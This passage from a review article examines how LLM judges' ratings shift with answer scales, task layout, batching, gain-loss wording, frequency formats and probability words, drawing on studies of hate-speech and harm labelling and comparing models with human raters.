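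A model that seems to be a strict rater may therefore just tend to give high numbers. A developer could check by having the judge rate the same replies once for harm and once for safety. A strict judge would give high harm scores and low safety scores, while a judge that tends to give high numbers would score both high. This tendency would explain differences between models better than differences between scales, because a judge could favor the high end of any scale, including one from −3 to 3.

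### Averaging over several judges

Since models err in different directions, some of their errors cancel when their scores are combined. If three judges have biases of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, the average size of their biases is 0.2, but their average score is off by only 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this idea by forming every possible group of three judges under several rules.

| The three judges differ in | Reduction in sentiment bias | Reduction in toxicity bias |
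|---|---|---|
| Model, with scale and prompt free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Using one model on three different scales reduced the toxicity bias by 25.2%, more than using three models on one scale, but nearly all of that reduction came from diluting the −3 to 3 scale with better ones. When the researchers left that scale out, the reduction was 4.6%. Avoiding a bad scale is therefore simpler than averaging it with others. Most of the benefit of adding judges came from the first extra one, and adding more judges beyond three helped little.

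Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge treats 0 as "not toxic", the average will be too high. Fujinuma found that models from the same family tend to favour the same numbers, so a panel of three Qwen models may be little better than one.

Fujinuma turned this weakness into a remedy by subtracting a small model's preferences from those of a larger relative:

adjusted preference for a score = log(large model's probability) − λ × log(small model's probability)

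The constant λ sets how much to subtract. If both models tend to give a 2 regardless of the summary, the subtraction removes some of that bias, so the larger model's score depends more on the text. For the largest Qwen model in the study, the average rank correlation with human ratings across the four scales rose from .39 to .44. The method works only if a developer can see the probability that each model assigns to every score.

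### The same question with different numbers

All the studies of judges' scales change the numbers but not the quantity being rated. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 0–1 and 0–100 scales look like a probability and a percentage, but the judge still rates how toxic the sentence is. Their judges gave similar ratings on the 1–7 and 0–100 scales, which is reassuring for a developer switching between them. That result doesn't show what would happen to the ratings if the question became "What is the chance that this reply harms someone?" or "How many of 100 readers would this reply harm?"

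In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, the human labels and the model ratings measure different quantities. Each label is the share of up to ten people who called a comment toxic or very toxic, while the models rated how toxic the comment was. A comment that everyone finds toxic but nobody finds very toxic would have the highest possible label but should get only a middling rating from a model. The rank correlation between labels and ratings was between .24 and .38 for every model, prompt and scale. The study suggests that the difference in quantities may explain these low correlations, although inconsistent labelling could also lower them. Asking the same models to estimate the share of people who would call each comment toxic would help separate the two explanations.

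## Whether LLM judges are more sensitive than people to how the task is laid out

The design of a labelling task includes whether to ask about one kind of harm or two, in what order, and how many texts to show at once. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had LLM judges label 3,000 tweets that people had already labelled under several designs. The share of tweets labelled as harmful varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much between designs for the models as for people. But one small model accounts for much of the difference, and at least one of the others probably varied less than people did.

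### How question order changed people's labels

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. According to their slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), 1,007 crowd workers labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some chose from a single list, while others answered up to two yes-or-no questions.

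| Design | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The second question appeared only after certain answers, so these differences may come from workers avoiding it rather than from question order. Workers asked about hate speech first could skip the offensive language question by answering yes, while those asked about offensive language first could skip the hate speech question by answering no. Workers in a hurry would therefore produce extra hate speech labels in the first design and extra "neither" labels in the second, which is the pattern in the table.

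The order of the tweets mattered even more. Workers labelled the same group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones.

### Five designs for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) removed the shortcut by asking everyone about both labels. They randomly assigned each of 917 American crowd workers to one of five designs, and three workers labeled each of 3,000 tweets in every design.

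| Design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

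Swapping the two screens changed the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points in the earlier experiment. The smaller change fits the shortcut explanation, although the two experiments used different tweets.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Workers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels side by side may have made them think too hard about the difference. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations and said they should have included a version with the options in reverse order.

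When workers went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often if it came second. Fatigue could explain this. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that a later study found hateful and offensive labels became slightly less likely as a task went on.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT separately on each of the five designs' labels for 2,250 tweets. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They tested each trained model on the other 750 tweets, using every design's labels. The models did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from other designs. If each design had given workers its own consistent idea of hate speech, matching the training and test designs should have helped. Much of the disagreement between designs was therefore probably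 noise that BERT couldn't learn. The models' predictions of hate speech also agreed more closely across designs (a Krippendorff's alpha of .75 to .84) than the workers' majority labels did (.48 to .60).

The training design made some difference. On test labels from all five designs combined, models trained on the single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of .772 for offensive language, and the others had .792 to .802. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets, so guessing scores .5.) Models also scored worse on offensive language when the test labels came from workers who had already gone through every tweet for hate speech, so a developer could mistake the effects of rater fatigue for a flaw in the filter.

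### Seven models and twelve designs

Reiter and colleagues gave the same tweets to seven LLMs and varied three things:

- The model labelled offensive language and hate speech together, with either one first, or in separate requests.
- Each prompt contained one tweet or six.
- The model gave only its labels, or added its confidence in each from 0% to 100%.

These choices make twelve designs. Every model labelled every tweet three times in each, with the same definitions throughout.

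The models usually gave the same labels when the same design was rerun, with a median kappa of 0.91 between runs. Between designs, the median kappa was 0.76. Random variation between runs explains little of that drop, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label from three runs.

Models that gave very consistent ratings across repeated runs were not always as consistent across designs. Llama 4 had the highest average kappa between runs, .97, but only .77 between designs. GPT-5.4 had .93 between runs and .84 between designs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did badly on both, with .46 and .35.

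The share of these tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design.

### How much comes from the run, the design and the model

To find out where this variation came from, Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of tweets labelled in each run, which gave 252 shares per label. They then treated each share as a sum:

share = overall average + model effect + design effect + model-by-design effect + run effect

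The model effect is how far a model's average is from the average of all seven models. The design effect is how far a design's average is from the average of all designs. The model-by-design effect accounts for the fact that the same design change can affect models differently. For example, putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share labeled as hate speech by 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The run effect is the variation that remains when the model and design stay the same.

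The table shows the typical size of each effect, as a standard deviation in percentage points. "Task design" combines the design effect with the model-by-design effect, because both come with the choice of design.

| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Run | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 |
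| Combined | 6.53 | 9.03 |

Sampling variation arises because a different 3,000 tweets would have given a slightly different share. If about a third are hate speech, it is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 3,000), or 0.86 points. To combine the sources, Reiter and colleagues added their squares and took the square root:

√(0.86² + 0.38² + 5.72² + 6.93²) = 9.03

The 95% margin of error for hate speech is ±1.7 points from sampling alone, but ±17.7 points with every source of error included. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the sampling error.

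Reiter and colleagues chose the models and designs, but the calculation treats them as a random sample of those a researcher might reasonably use. A different selection could have given a much larger or smaller margin.

### Comparing the models with people

The paper's abstract reports a spread between designs of 5.6 to 5.7 points for the models and 2.7 to 3.3 points for people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because half of the models' designs asked for confidence scores and none of the people's did. Without those designs, the models' spread was 1.4 times the people's for offensive language (4.63 points compared with 3.31) and 1.9 times for hate speech (5.13 compared with 2.70).

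The remaining designs still don't match, because no person labelled six tweets on one screen and no model ticked boxes in a list. The choice of designs matters a good deal, since dropping the single-screen design would reduce the human spread for offensive language from 3.3 points to 2.2.

The choice of models matters even more. Reiter and colleagues report how much each design choice moved each model's labels. If these effects are additive, each model's labels would vary across the six designs without confidence scores by roughly the following amounts.

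| | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 7.4 |

The true spreads may be larger for some models, because one choice can change the effect of another. Still, the seven estimates combine to 5.0 points for offensive language and 4.7 for hate speech, close to the reported 4.63 and 5.13. Without Llama 3.1 8B, they combine to 2.9 and 4.1, so the models would be slightly steadier than people on offensive language but still less steady on hate speech. By these estimates, GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 are steadier than people on both.

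The human figures are also averages over about 180 people per design, so if some people reacted to a design in opposite directions, their reactions partly cancelled out. A single model's figures are not averaged across raters. Averaging the seven models' labels in the same way would give a spread of about 3.5 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech, so a panel of models may be no more sensitive than a crowd. We don't know how sensitive an individual person is, because each worker saw only one design.

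The models look more consistent across designs when labels are compared tweet by tweet instead of by overall share. Workers' majority labels from different designs agreed less (an alpha of .63 to .74 for offensive language and .48 to .60 for hate speech) than a typical model's labels did. But each human majority came from a different group of three people, so some of that disagreement didn't come from the design.

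### Asking for two labels at once

Reiter and colleagues report that asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points and raised the models' by 2.7. If people and models react in opposite directions, testing a design on people could lead a developer to correct a model in the wrong direction.

However, the human drop seems to come from the single-screen design, where people labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive, compared with an average of 57.7% in the other four designs. The models had to answer for both labels in a fixed order, which is more like the human designs with two screens per tweet, where people labelled about 59% of tweets offensive. When people went through all the tweets for one label at a time, they labelled 54.4% or 59.0% offensive, depending on which label came first. On that comparison, assigning both labels together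 did not lower people's use of the offensive label.

Yue and Vance (2026) provide better evidence of a reversal in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of comments on news sites. They measured how much more likely a reply was to be labelled toxic if the comment it answered was toxic. When raters could see the earlier comment, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 for people but fell for all seven LLMs tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

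Models may also react to their own earlier answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, including both Llama 3.1 models, on pairs of questions such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong set the first answer to yes or no and measured how the second answer changed. An earlier yes made a later yes more likely for some pairs and less likely for others.

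A similar reaction might explain why asking about offensive language first raised the share of text labeled hate speech by 11.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 5.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, compared with separate requests. It can't explain why the same design raised the share labeled offensive, because the model had no earlier answer to react to.

Studies of order effects can also make people look steadier than they are. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a survey experiment about affordable housing, found that question order significantly shifted the answers of four open models but not people's answers. However, the margin of error for people was wide enough to include shifts as large as two of the models showed, and the paper says its tests can't establish that any model was more sensitive than people.

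### Asking for confidence

Asking a model how confident it is can change the label it gives a tweet. On average, asking raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share labelled hate speech fell by 12.3 points. Confidence scores also depended on the prompt design, with average confidence in the offensive language labels 6.6 points lower when a prompt contained six tweets.

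Reiter and colleagues conclude that stated confidence doesn't measure stability across designs, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Stated confidence differed from the actual rate of agreement with another design by an average of 5 to 6 points, compared with 7 to 10 points for agreement with another run. Low confidence was also a useful warning that a label might change between designs. When a tweet whose label changed was paired with one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the changed one in about 93% of pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

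But knowing which labels are uncertain isn't enough to predict how another design would change the overall share. Suppose a model is unsure about 300 of the 3,000 tweets. With the same confidence scores, a new design could flip all 300 labels in the same direction, which would move the share by 10 points, or flip 150 each way, which would leave it unchanged.

### Wording, batches and newer models

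Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant, so their margins don't include variation caused by wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the prompt, the judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of the replies from one chatbot, DeepSeek V3, as harmful. Prompts that differed only in surface wording produced gaps of up to 20.1 percentage points.

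Most of this variation probably came from copyright, which made up a quarter of the test requests. The share of copyright replies labeled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Harassment didn't vary at all, because the judge labeled none of those replies harmful under any prompt. Zhang didn't give the prompts to people, so the results can't show whether rewording affects models more than it affects people.

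The evidence on putting several texts in one prompt is more reassuring. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation. For six of them, accuracy fell by less than 2 points when the prompt contained 100 tweets instead of one. Asking for up to ten labels at once also had little effect on most models' accuracy.

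These results don't contradict Reiter and colleagues', because accuracy can stay the same while the share of positive labels changes. A judge that wrongly clears 10 tweets in 100 and one that wrongly flags 10 are both 90% accurate, but the second flags 20 more tweets than the first. The tasks also differed, and deciding whether a tweet is about content moderation probably leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether it is hateful.

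Reiter and colleagues' choice of models is a more serious limitation. They included no Claude or Gemini models, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini are small, old models that a developer might no longer choose. GPT-5.4's results suggest that stronger models may be steadier, but Mistral Large 3 was one of the least steady on hate speech, so size alone doesn't guarantee steadiness. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 changed only 2.4% of its toxicity labels when it labelled the same comments again, but this tests repeatability rather than sensitivity to layout, and Llama 4 was also highly repeatable.

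### Checking a design before using it

Reiter and colleagues recommend an audit for anyone who wants to report how common a harm is. The researcher has the same model label the same texts under at least two reasonable designs, then compares the share of texts labeled harmful and checks which labels changed. The designs should differ in ways that could shift the line between harmful and harmless, such as the number of texts per prompt. Anyone considering several models should repeat the audit for each, since the same change can raise one model's share and lower another's.

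Labelling all 3,000 tweets three times, with one tweet per prompt and no confidence scores, cost only $12.33 with GPT-5.4 and $0.73 with GPT-4o-mini. Putting six tweets in each prompt cut the cost by about three quarters.

Testing two designs can reveal that layout affects the ratings, but it can't show the full extent of the effect. A study that depends on the exact share of posts rated harmful should therefore test more designs and report the range of results. A study that only compares groups or years is safer using one design throughout, as long as the design affects all of them equally. The comparison could be misleading if, for instance, putting six posts in a prompt made a judge more lenient towards slang and one group used more slang than the others.

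## Whether language models react to percentages, frequencies and risk words as people do

Language models mostly convert correctly between formats when they write out a calculation that has one right answer. When they answer immediately, or when nobody can calculate the right answer, wording that shouldn't matter often changes their answers, though not always in the way it changes people's. Models don't treat "20%" and "20 out of 100" as the same risk in every task, as they would if they always converted exactly. Nor do they always react more strongly to the count, as the clinicians who read about Mr. Jones did and as a model that imitates human writing might.

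The evidence on harm ratings is indirect. A direct test would ask LLM judges for a risk rating, a probability, a frequency and a severity grade for the same harmful items, but none of the closest studies did this. They used prize draws, medical-test problems, requests for advice and everyday inferences, and none asked the model how many people out of 100 would be harmed. Some varied the description of a risk given to the model, while others varied the required answer format.

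Even a direct test could mislead if it found no difference between formats. A judge that interprets percentages correctly would show no difference, but so would one that rates every reply 4 out of 7. Researchers would also have to change the risk itself, say from 20% to 40%, and check that the ratings rise.

### A large tray or a small one

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested digital twins, which are models prompted to answer as particular people would, for denominator neglect. The twins' profiles came from a survey of 2,058 Americans who had done the same tasks. In one task, similar to the jelly-bean experiment, the twin chose between a large tray and a small one, and choosing the large tray counted as denominator neglect.

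| | Chose the large tray | Agreed with the real person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 87% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 63.8% |

According to Zhang and Ma, only DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced the human result, in which a sizeable minority chose the large tray. Qwen and Gemma did not, because they chose that tray too often. They appear to have shown far more denominator neglect than people did.

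Even V4-Flash matched only the overall share. If its choices were unrelated to the person in the profile, they would still agree with that person's choice about 52% of the time (0.36 × 0.43 + 0.64 × 0.57), and the observed agreement was almost exactly that. DeepSeek V3-0324 agreed with people more often, but only because it always chose the small tray, as most people do.

A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first can also give near-unanimous answers, which would look like a strong preference about trays. Researchers can rule this out only by swapping the order of the options. The twins were also playing a character, which a harm judge usually doesn't do, and the prompts didn't ask for reasoning.

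The other main explanation for the human reaction to counts is the affect heuristic, which also leads people to see beneficial things as less risky. In Zhang and Ma's human data, ratings of risk and benefit correlated at −.33 for alcohol and −.37 for pesticides. Gemma's twins came fairly close, at −.20 and −.38, but Qwen's had a positive correlation of .17 for both. Yet both models usually chose the large tray. Since a model can show one human reaction to risk without showing another, a developer can't infer how it will respond to "20 out of 100" from its results on other classic tasks.

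### Natural frequencies when the model can already do the sum

Natural frequencies help people with problems like the mammogram example because they simplify the arithmetic, but many models can solve such problems without them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) introduces new problems of this type, with the numbers given either as probabilities or as natural frequencies out of 10,000.

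All six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3-8B, came so close to the right answers when the question used probabilities that natural frequencies could hardly improve them. This doesn't show that the models would ignore the format in a harder task.

The near-perfect scores did depend on Jhang's layout, which put the numbers in a structured table. When Jhang put percentages into short stories and asked for a single estimate, gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned before answering, was still off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Four models that didn't reason first did much worse, with average errors of 11 points for Gemma 4 26B, 16 for GPT-4o-mini, 24 for Nemotron 3.5 and 26 for Qwen3-8B. Natural frequencies could have reduced these errors, but the stories used only percentages.

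In a later experiment, Jhang gave four models problems containing either percentages or frequencies and checked whether their answers repeated a number from the problem. On a 0–100 answer scale, 31% of answers repeated a number when the problem used percentages and 5% when it used frequencies. A model can easily reuse a percentage because it is already in the form of an answer, while a count above 100 is outside the scale.

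Less repetition doesn't necessarily mean better answers. When Jhang changed the answer scale to 0–13 or 0–15, models given percentages almost stopped repeating them, but their average error rose by nearly 7 points. Jhang also warns that a matching number doesn't prove that the model copied it.

This may matter for harm ratings when the reply being rated contains a figure. Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug causes breathing problems in 5% of babies, and a judge has to state the chance of harm as a percentage. The judge might repeat the 5%, even if the reply leaves out a warning and so makes harm more likely. It might do this less often if the reply gave the figure as "50 out of 1,000". This format effect would not involve human emotion, and it would depend on whether the reply and the judge's answer used the same format.

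### Equal chances worded as gains or losses

Two studies from late 2026 tested gain-loss framing, not frequency format. "An 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of not succeeding" contain the same information but name different outcomes. Changing "20%" to "20 out of 100" keeps the same outcome and changes only how its chance is written. A model could react to either change without reacting to the other.

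Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice in 240 situations involving health, money, careers or legal rights. Each model advised for or against an action or answered "uncertain", and scored the action's risk from 1 to 5. Switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. In 98% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain", so models rarely switched between advising for and against the action. Most often, the answer changed from "uncertain" under gain wording (such as a 40% chance of success) to advice against the action under loss wording (a 60% chance of not succeeding).

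The risk score is the part closest to a harm rating. Loss wording raised it for every model, by an average of 0.285 points, or about 7% of the range. The rise was 0.535 points when the action had a 20% chance of success and 0.109 points when it had an 80% chance. People who read a sample of the advice without knowing which wording had produced it also rated the loss versions as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5), so the wording affected the advice as well as the score.

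Random variation explains little of this. With conversational versions of the prompts, three of the models gave different recommendations in 7% of comparisons when the same wording was repeated and in 34% when it changed from gain to loss. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the share of recommendations that changed to 6.7% and removed the average difference in risk scores. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves helped less, and 22.8% still changed.

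A judge's prompt could include both numbers in the same way, such as "5% of babies have breathing problems and 95% do not". It is unknown whether that would also remove a difference between percentages and counts. It might even create a new effect, since adding the 95% could lead a judge to rate the harm lower than it would if given only the 5%.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses a version of a classic problem in which 600 people, or 600 units of something else, are at risk. The safe option keeps a third of them for certain, while the risky option keeps either all or none. People tend to choose the safe option when they read that 200 will be saved (gain wording) and to gamble when they read that 400 will die (loss wording). The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option with gain wording than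 with loss wording, before and after reading extra facts about the options.

| Model | No extra facts | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 points | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Among 198 students who did the task, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after reading at most one fact. All six models had a larger gap when they read no facts, but the comparison is rough. The students saw each topic in only one wording, with the gain versions first, whereas the models saw every topic in both wordings.

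The smaller gaps with more facts resemble what Freeman and colleagues found with people, whose reaction to counts mostly disappeared when they read a description of the patient. But most of the extra facts counted against the risky option, so they could have moved a model towards the safe choice whatever the wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap was as large with four facts as with none, so a long case file may not stop a weak judge from reacting to the wording of one sentence.

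Chandramouli and Gernand also describe an experiment by Ge and colleagues (2026) on 20 models, in which gain-loss wording changed the choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. The conversational models also chose differently depending on whether they read a description of the odds or saw a record of past outcomes. The second result is more relevant to frequencies, because natural frequencies come from counting past outcomes.

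Reasoning doesn't seem to protect models from changes in wording as well when they give advice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can both reason before they answer, changed about a third of their recommendations in the study by Zhang and colleagues. This may be because a model can calculate the average outcome of a gamble and find that both wordings describe the same bet, but no calculation shows whether somebody should change career. Rating the harm in a chatbot's reply is more like the career question.

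### One estimate, several estimates or a written calculation

Jhang also tested whether the effect of gain-loss framing depends on how the question asks for a probability. In these problems, 60% of cases belonged to one group and 40% to another, and the model had to find the overall chance of success. For example, if the groups succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the answer is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40, or 46%. A second version of each problem gave the groups' failure rates instead but still asked for the chance of success. The table shows results averaged over four models, in percentage points.

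| What the model had to give | Difference between success and failure wording | Average error on medical-test-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| The arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Several estimates | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Several estimates, each with a weight | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Writing out the arithmetic nearly eliminated both problems. Asking for several estimates reduced the effect of wording but made the answers to the other problems less accurate, so a judge that is more consistent across wordings isn't necessarily more accurate. Arithmetic would also help a harm judge less, because the inputs are harder to estimate than to multiply. To estimate the chance that a breastfed baby comes to harm, the judge would first have to guess how many mothers take opioids and how many of their babies react badly.

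In one example, Jhang described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, which average 1.925%. The two methods don't always agree this closely.

In one test, Jhang told models what had happened and then asked for the probability that it had happened, so the answer should be close to 100%. When asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120b gave answers about 10 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers about 4 points closer.

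The two methods also differed in how much an irrelevant number affected them. Jhang told models that a random number generator had produced a figure, asked whether the true quantity was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. The effect of the figure is

anchoring index = (ln estimate after high figure − ln estimate after low figure) / (ln high figure − ln low figure)

An index of 0 means the random figure had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. For Qwen3-8B, the index was .95 with one estimate and .34 with five. The high figure was 2.25 times the low one, so an index of .95 means the estimate was typically more than twice as large after the high figure as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, asking for five estimates raised the index from .04 to .20.

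This matters to anyone who wants to give a judge examples of known risks, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for people. A weak model's answers might shift towards the figures for lightning or coin tosses, whether or not they are relevant. However, the anchoring questions were about factual quantities, and an example of a known risk, unlike a random number, gives useful information.

Asking a model for five estimates may also make it less likely to answer at the very ends of the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had 15 model set-ups estimate the probability of everyday conclusions before and after a new piece of information. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if a water-splashing festival is on nearby. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

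As a side effect, some models reacted less to the new information. The most affected model's answers moved 13.7 points less, while the least affected model's moved as much as before. If a harm judge gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, replies that are nearly safe would be easier to rank. But a judge that reacts less to new information might also give too little weight to the one sentence that makes a reply dangerous. Nobody has shown either effect in harm ratings, and the everyday conclusions had no correct probabilities to check the answers against.

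Four of the set-ups in Jhang's first study gave more coherent probabilities when asked for related ones in a single response instead of in separate requests. Coherence requires, for example, that Tomasz be no more likely to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. Asking about the combined statement and its parts together lowered the probability given to the combined statement, relative to its less likely part, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Harm questions have the same structure, since the chance that a drug puts a baby in hospital can't exceed the chance that it harms the baby.

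### Answer scales that look like counts

"How many out of 100?" and "What percentage?" have the same possible answers, so a model's preference for certain numbers should affect both questions equally. Any difference between its answers would have to come from its reaction to the idea of 100 people, which experiments on unusual answer scales cannot measure.

Such experiments are relevant to frequency questions with other totals. Jhang's four models made errors about 7 points larger on average when they answered percentage problems on a scale of 0–13 or 0–15 instead of 0–100. For frequency problems, the increase was 8.2 points on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 on the 0–15 scale. Earlier exploratory tests had suggested that smaller scales might help some models, including Qwen3-8B, but in the later, larger experiment they increased errors on average.

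In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of the total. A 0–20 scale made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones, given the model's accuracy.

Both results can be true, because Jhang measured numerical accuracy, and a confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones without being numerically accurate. The scales may also matter, because each step on a 0–20 scale is exactly 5 percentage points, while each step on a 0–13 scale is about 7.7. A developer who wants a frequency rating would therefore do better to ask about 20 or 100 patients than about 13, but a model's confidence in its own answers is very weak evidence of how it would estimate harm to someone else.

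### What models mean by "unlikely"

Models put probability words in much the same order as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models turn 11 words and phrases into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. People disagree about this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

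The models gave higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". The averages for the two words add up to 85 among people, which is 15 short of 100, and to about 96 among models. The difference between models and people was on average 2.1 points larger for negative words, but that result was borderline and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

If a chatbot writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore take the risk to be lower than the chatbot meant. An LLM judge might miss this because it would tend to read the word as the chatbot did. However, the test used words on their own, and people read the same word differently depending on how severe the event is. Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Belem and colleagues, which found that models gave a probability word a higher number when they believed the statement it described. This bias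 was much larger in models than in people. A judge that believes a drug is dangerous may read "side effects are possible" as a stronger warning than the patient would.

Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more consistent but caused errors in some of the smaller models. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversed the scale and in one run put "impossible" at 90%. In one case, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Written arithmetic had helped Jhang's models because it gave them a calculation to follow, which a word on its own does not provide.

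Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate request, turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, while always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25 points. A project that has one weak model write likelihood labels and another convert them into scores could lose most of the information.

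Models choose words for risk predictions less reliably than these averages suggest. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about subjects such as cancer, severe drug allergies and restaurants. Each prediction was a set of 100 probabilities, which the model described with one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they didn't always choose phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher probabilities. When the models were given the most likely value directly, the subject affected their choices less but the ordering problem remained, so difficulty reading the 100 numbers wasn't the only cause.

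The scoring may have made the models look somewhat worse than they were, because it deducted points for any phrase a model never used. The seven phrases match the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "exceptionally unlikely" means less than 1% and "virtually certain" more than 99%. The simulated predictions centred on values between 5% and 95%, so a model that followed the panel's definitions would never have used either phrase. Six of the nine models also had eight billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the models most developers would now choose as judges.

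## What format does to pass-or-fail labels and preference data

A change of question format can shift ratings enough to change which items fail a safety test, even if the items stay in the same order. When a data set mixes ratings from two formats, the shift can also change the order. Comparing two responses directly avoids the shift, but it doesn't show whether either response is safe, and style sways LLM judges more easily when they compare responses than when they rate each one separately.

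### Eight patients on two scales

The clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's study rated eight patients on one of two probability scales. The table gives their mean ratings, with the most dangerous patient first.

| Case | Steps of ten | Many small options | At or above .30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .63 | .38 | On both scales |
| 2 | .62 | .35 | On both scales |
| 3 | .52 | .27 | On the first only |
| 4 | .52 | .27 | On the first only |
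| 8 | .39 | .15 | On the first only |
| 7 | .26 | .05 | On neither |
| 6 | .22 | .04 | On neither |
| 1 | .15 | .03 | On neither |

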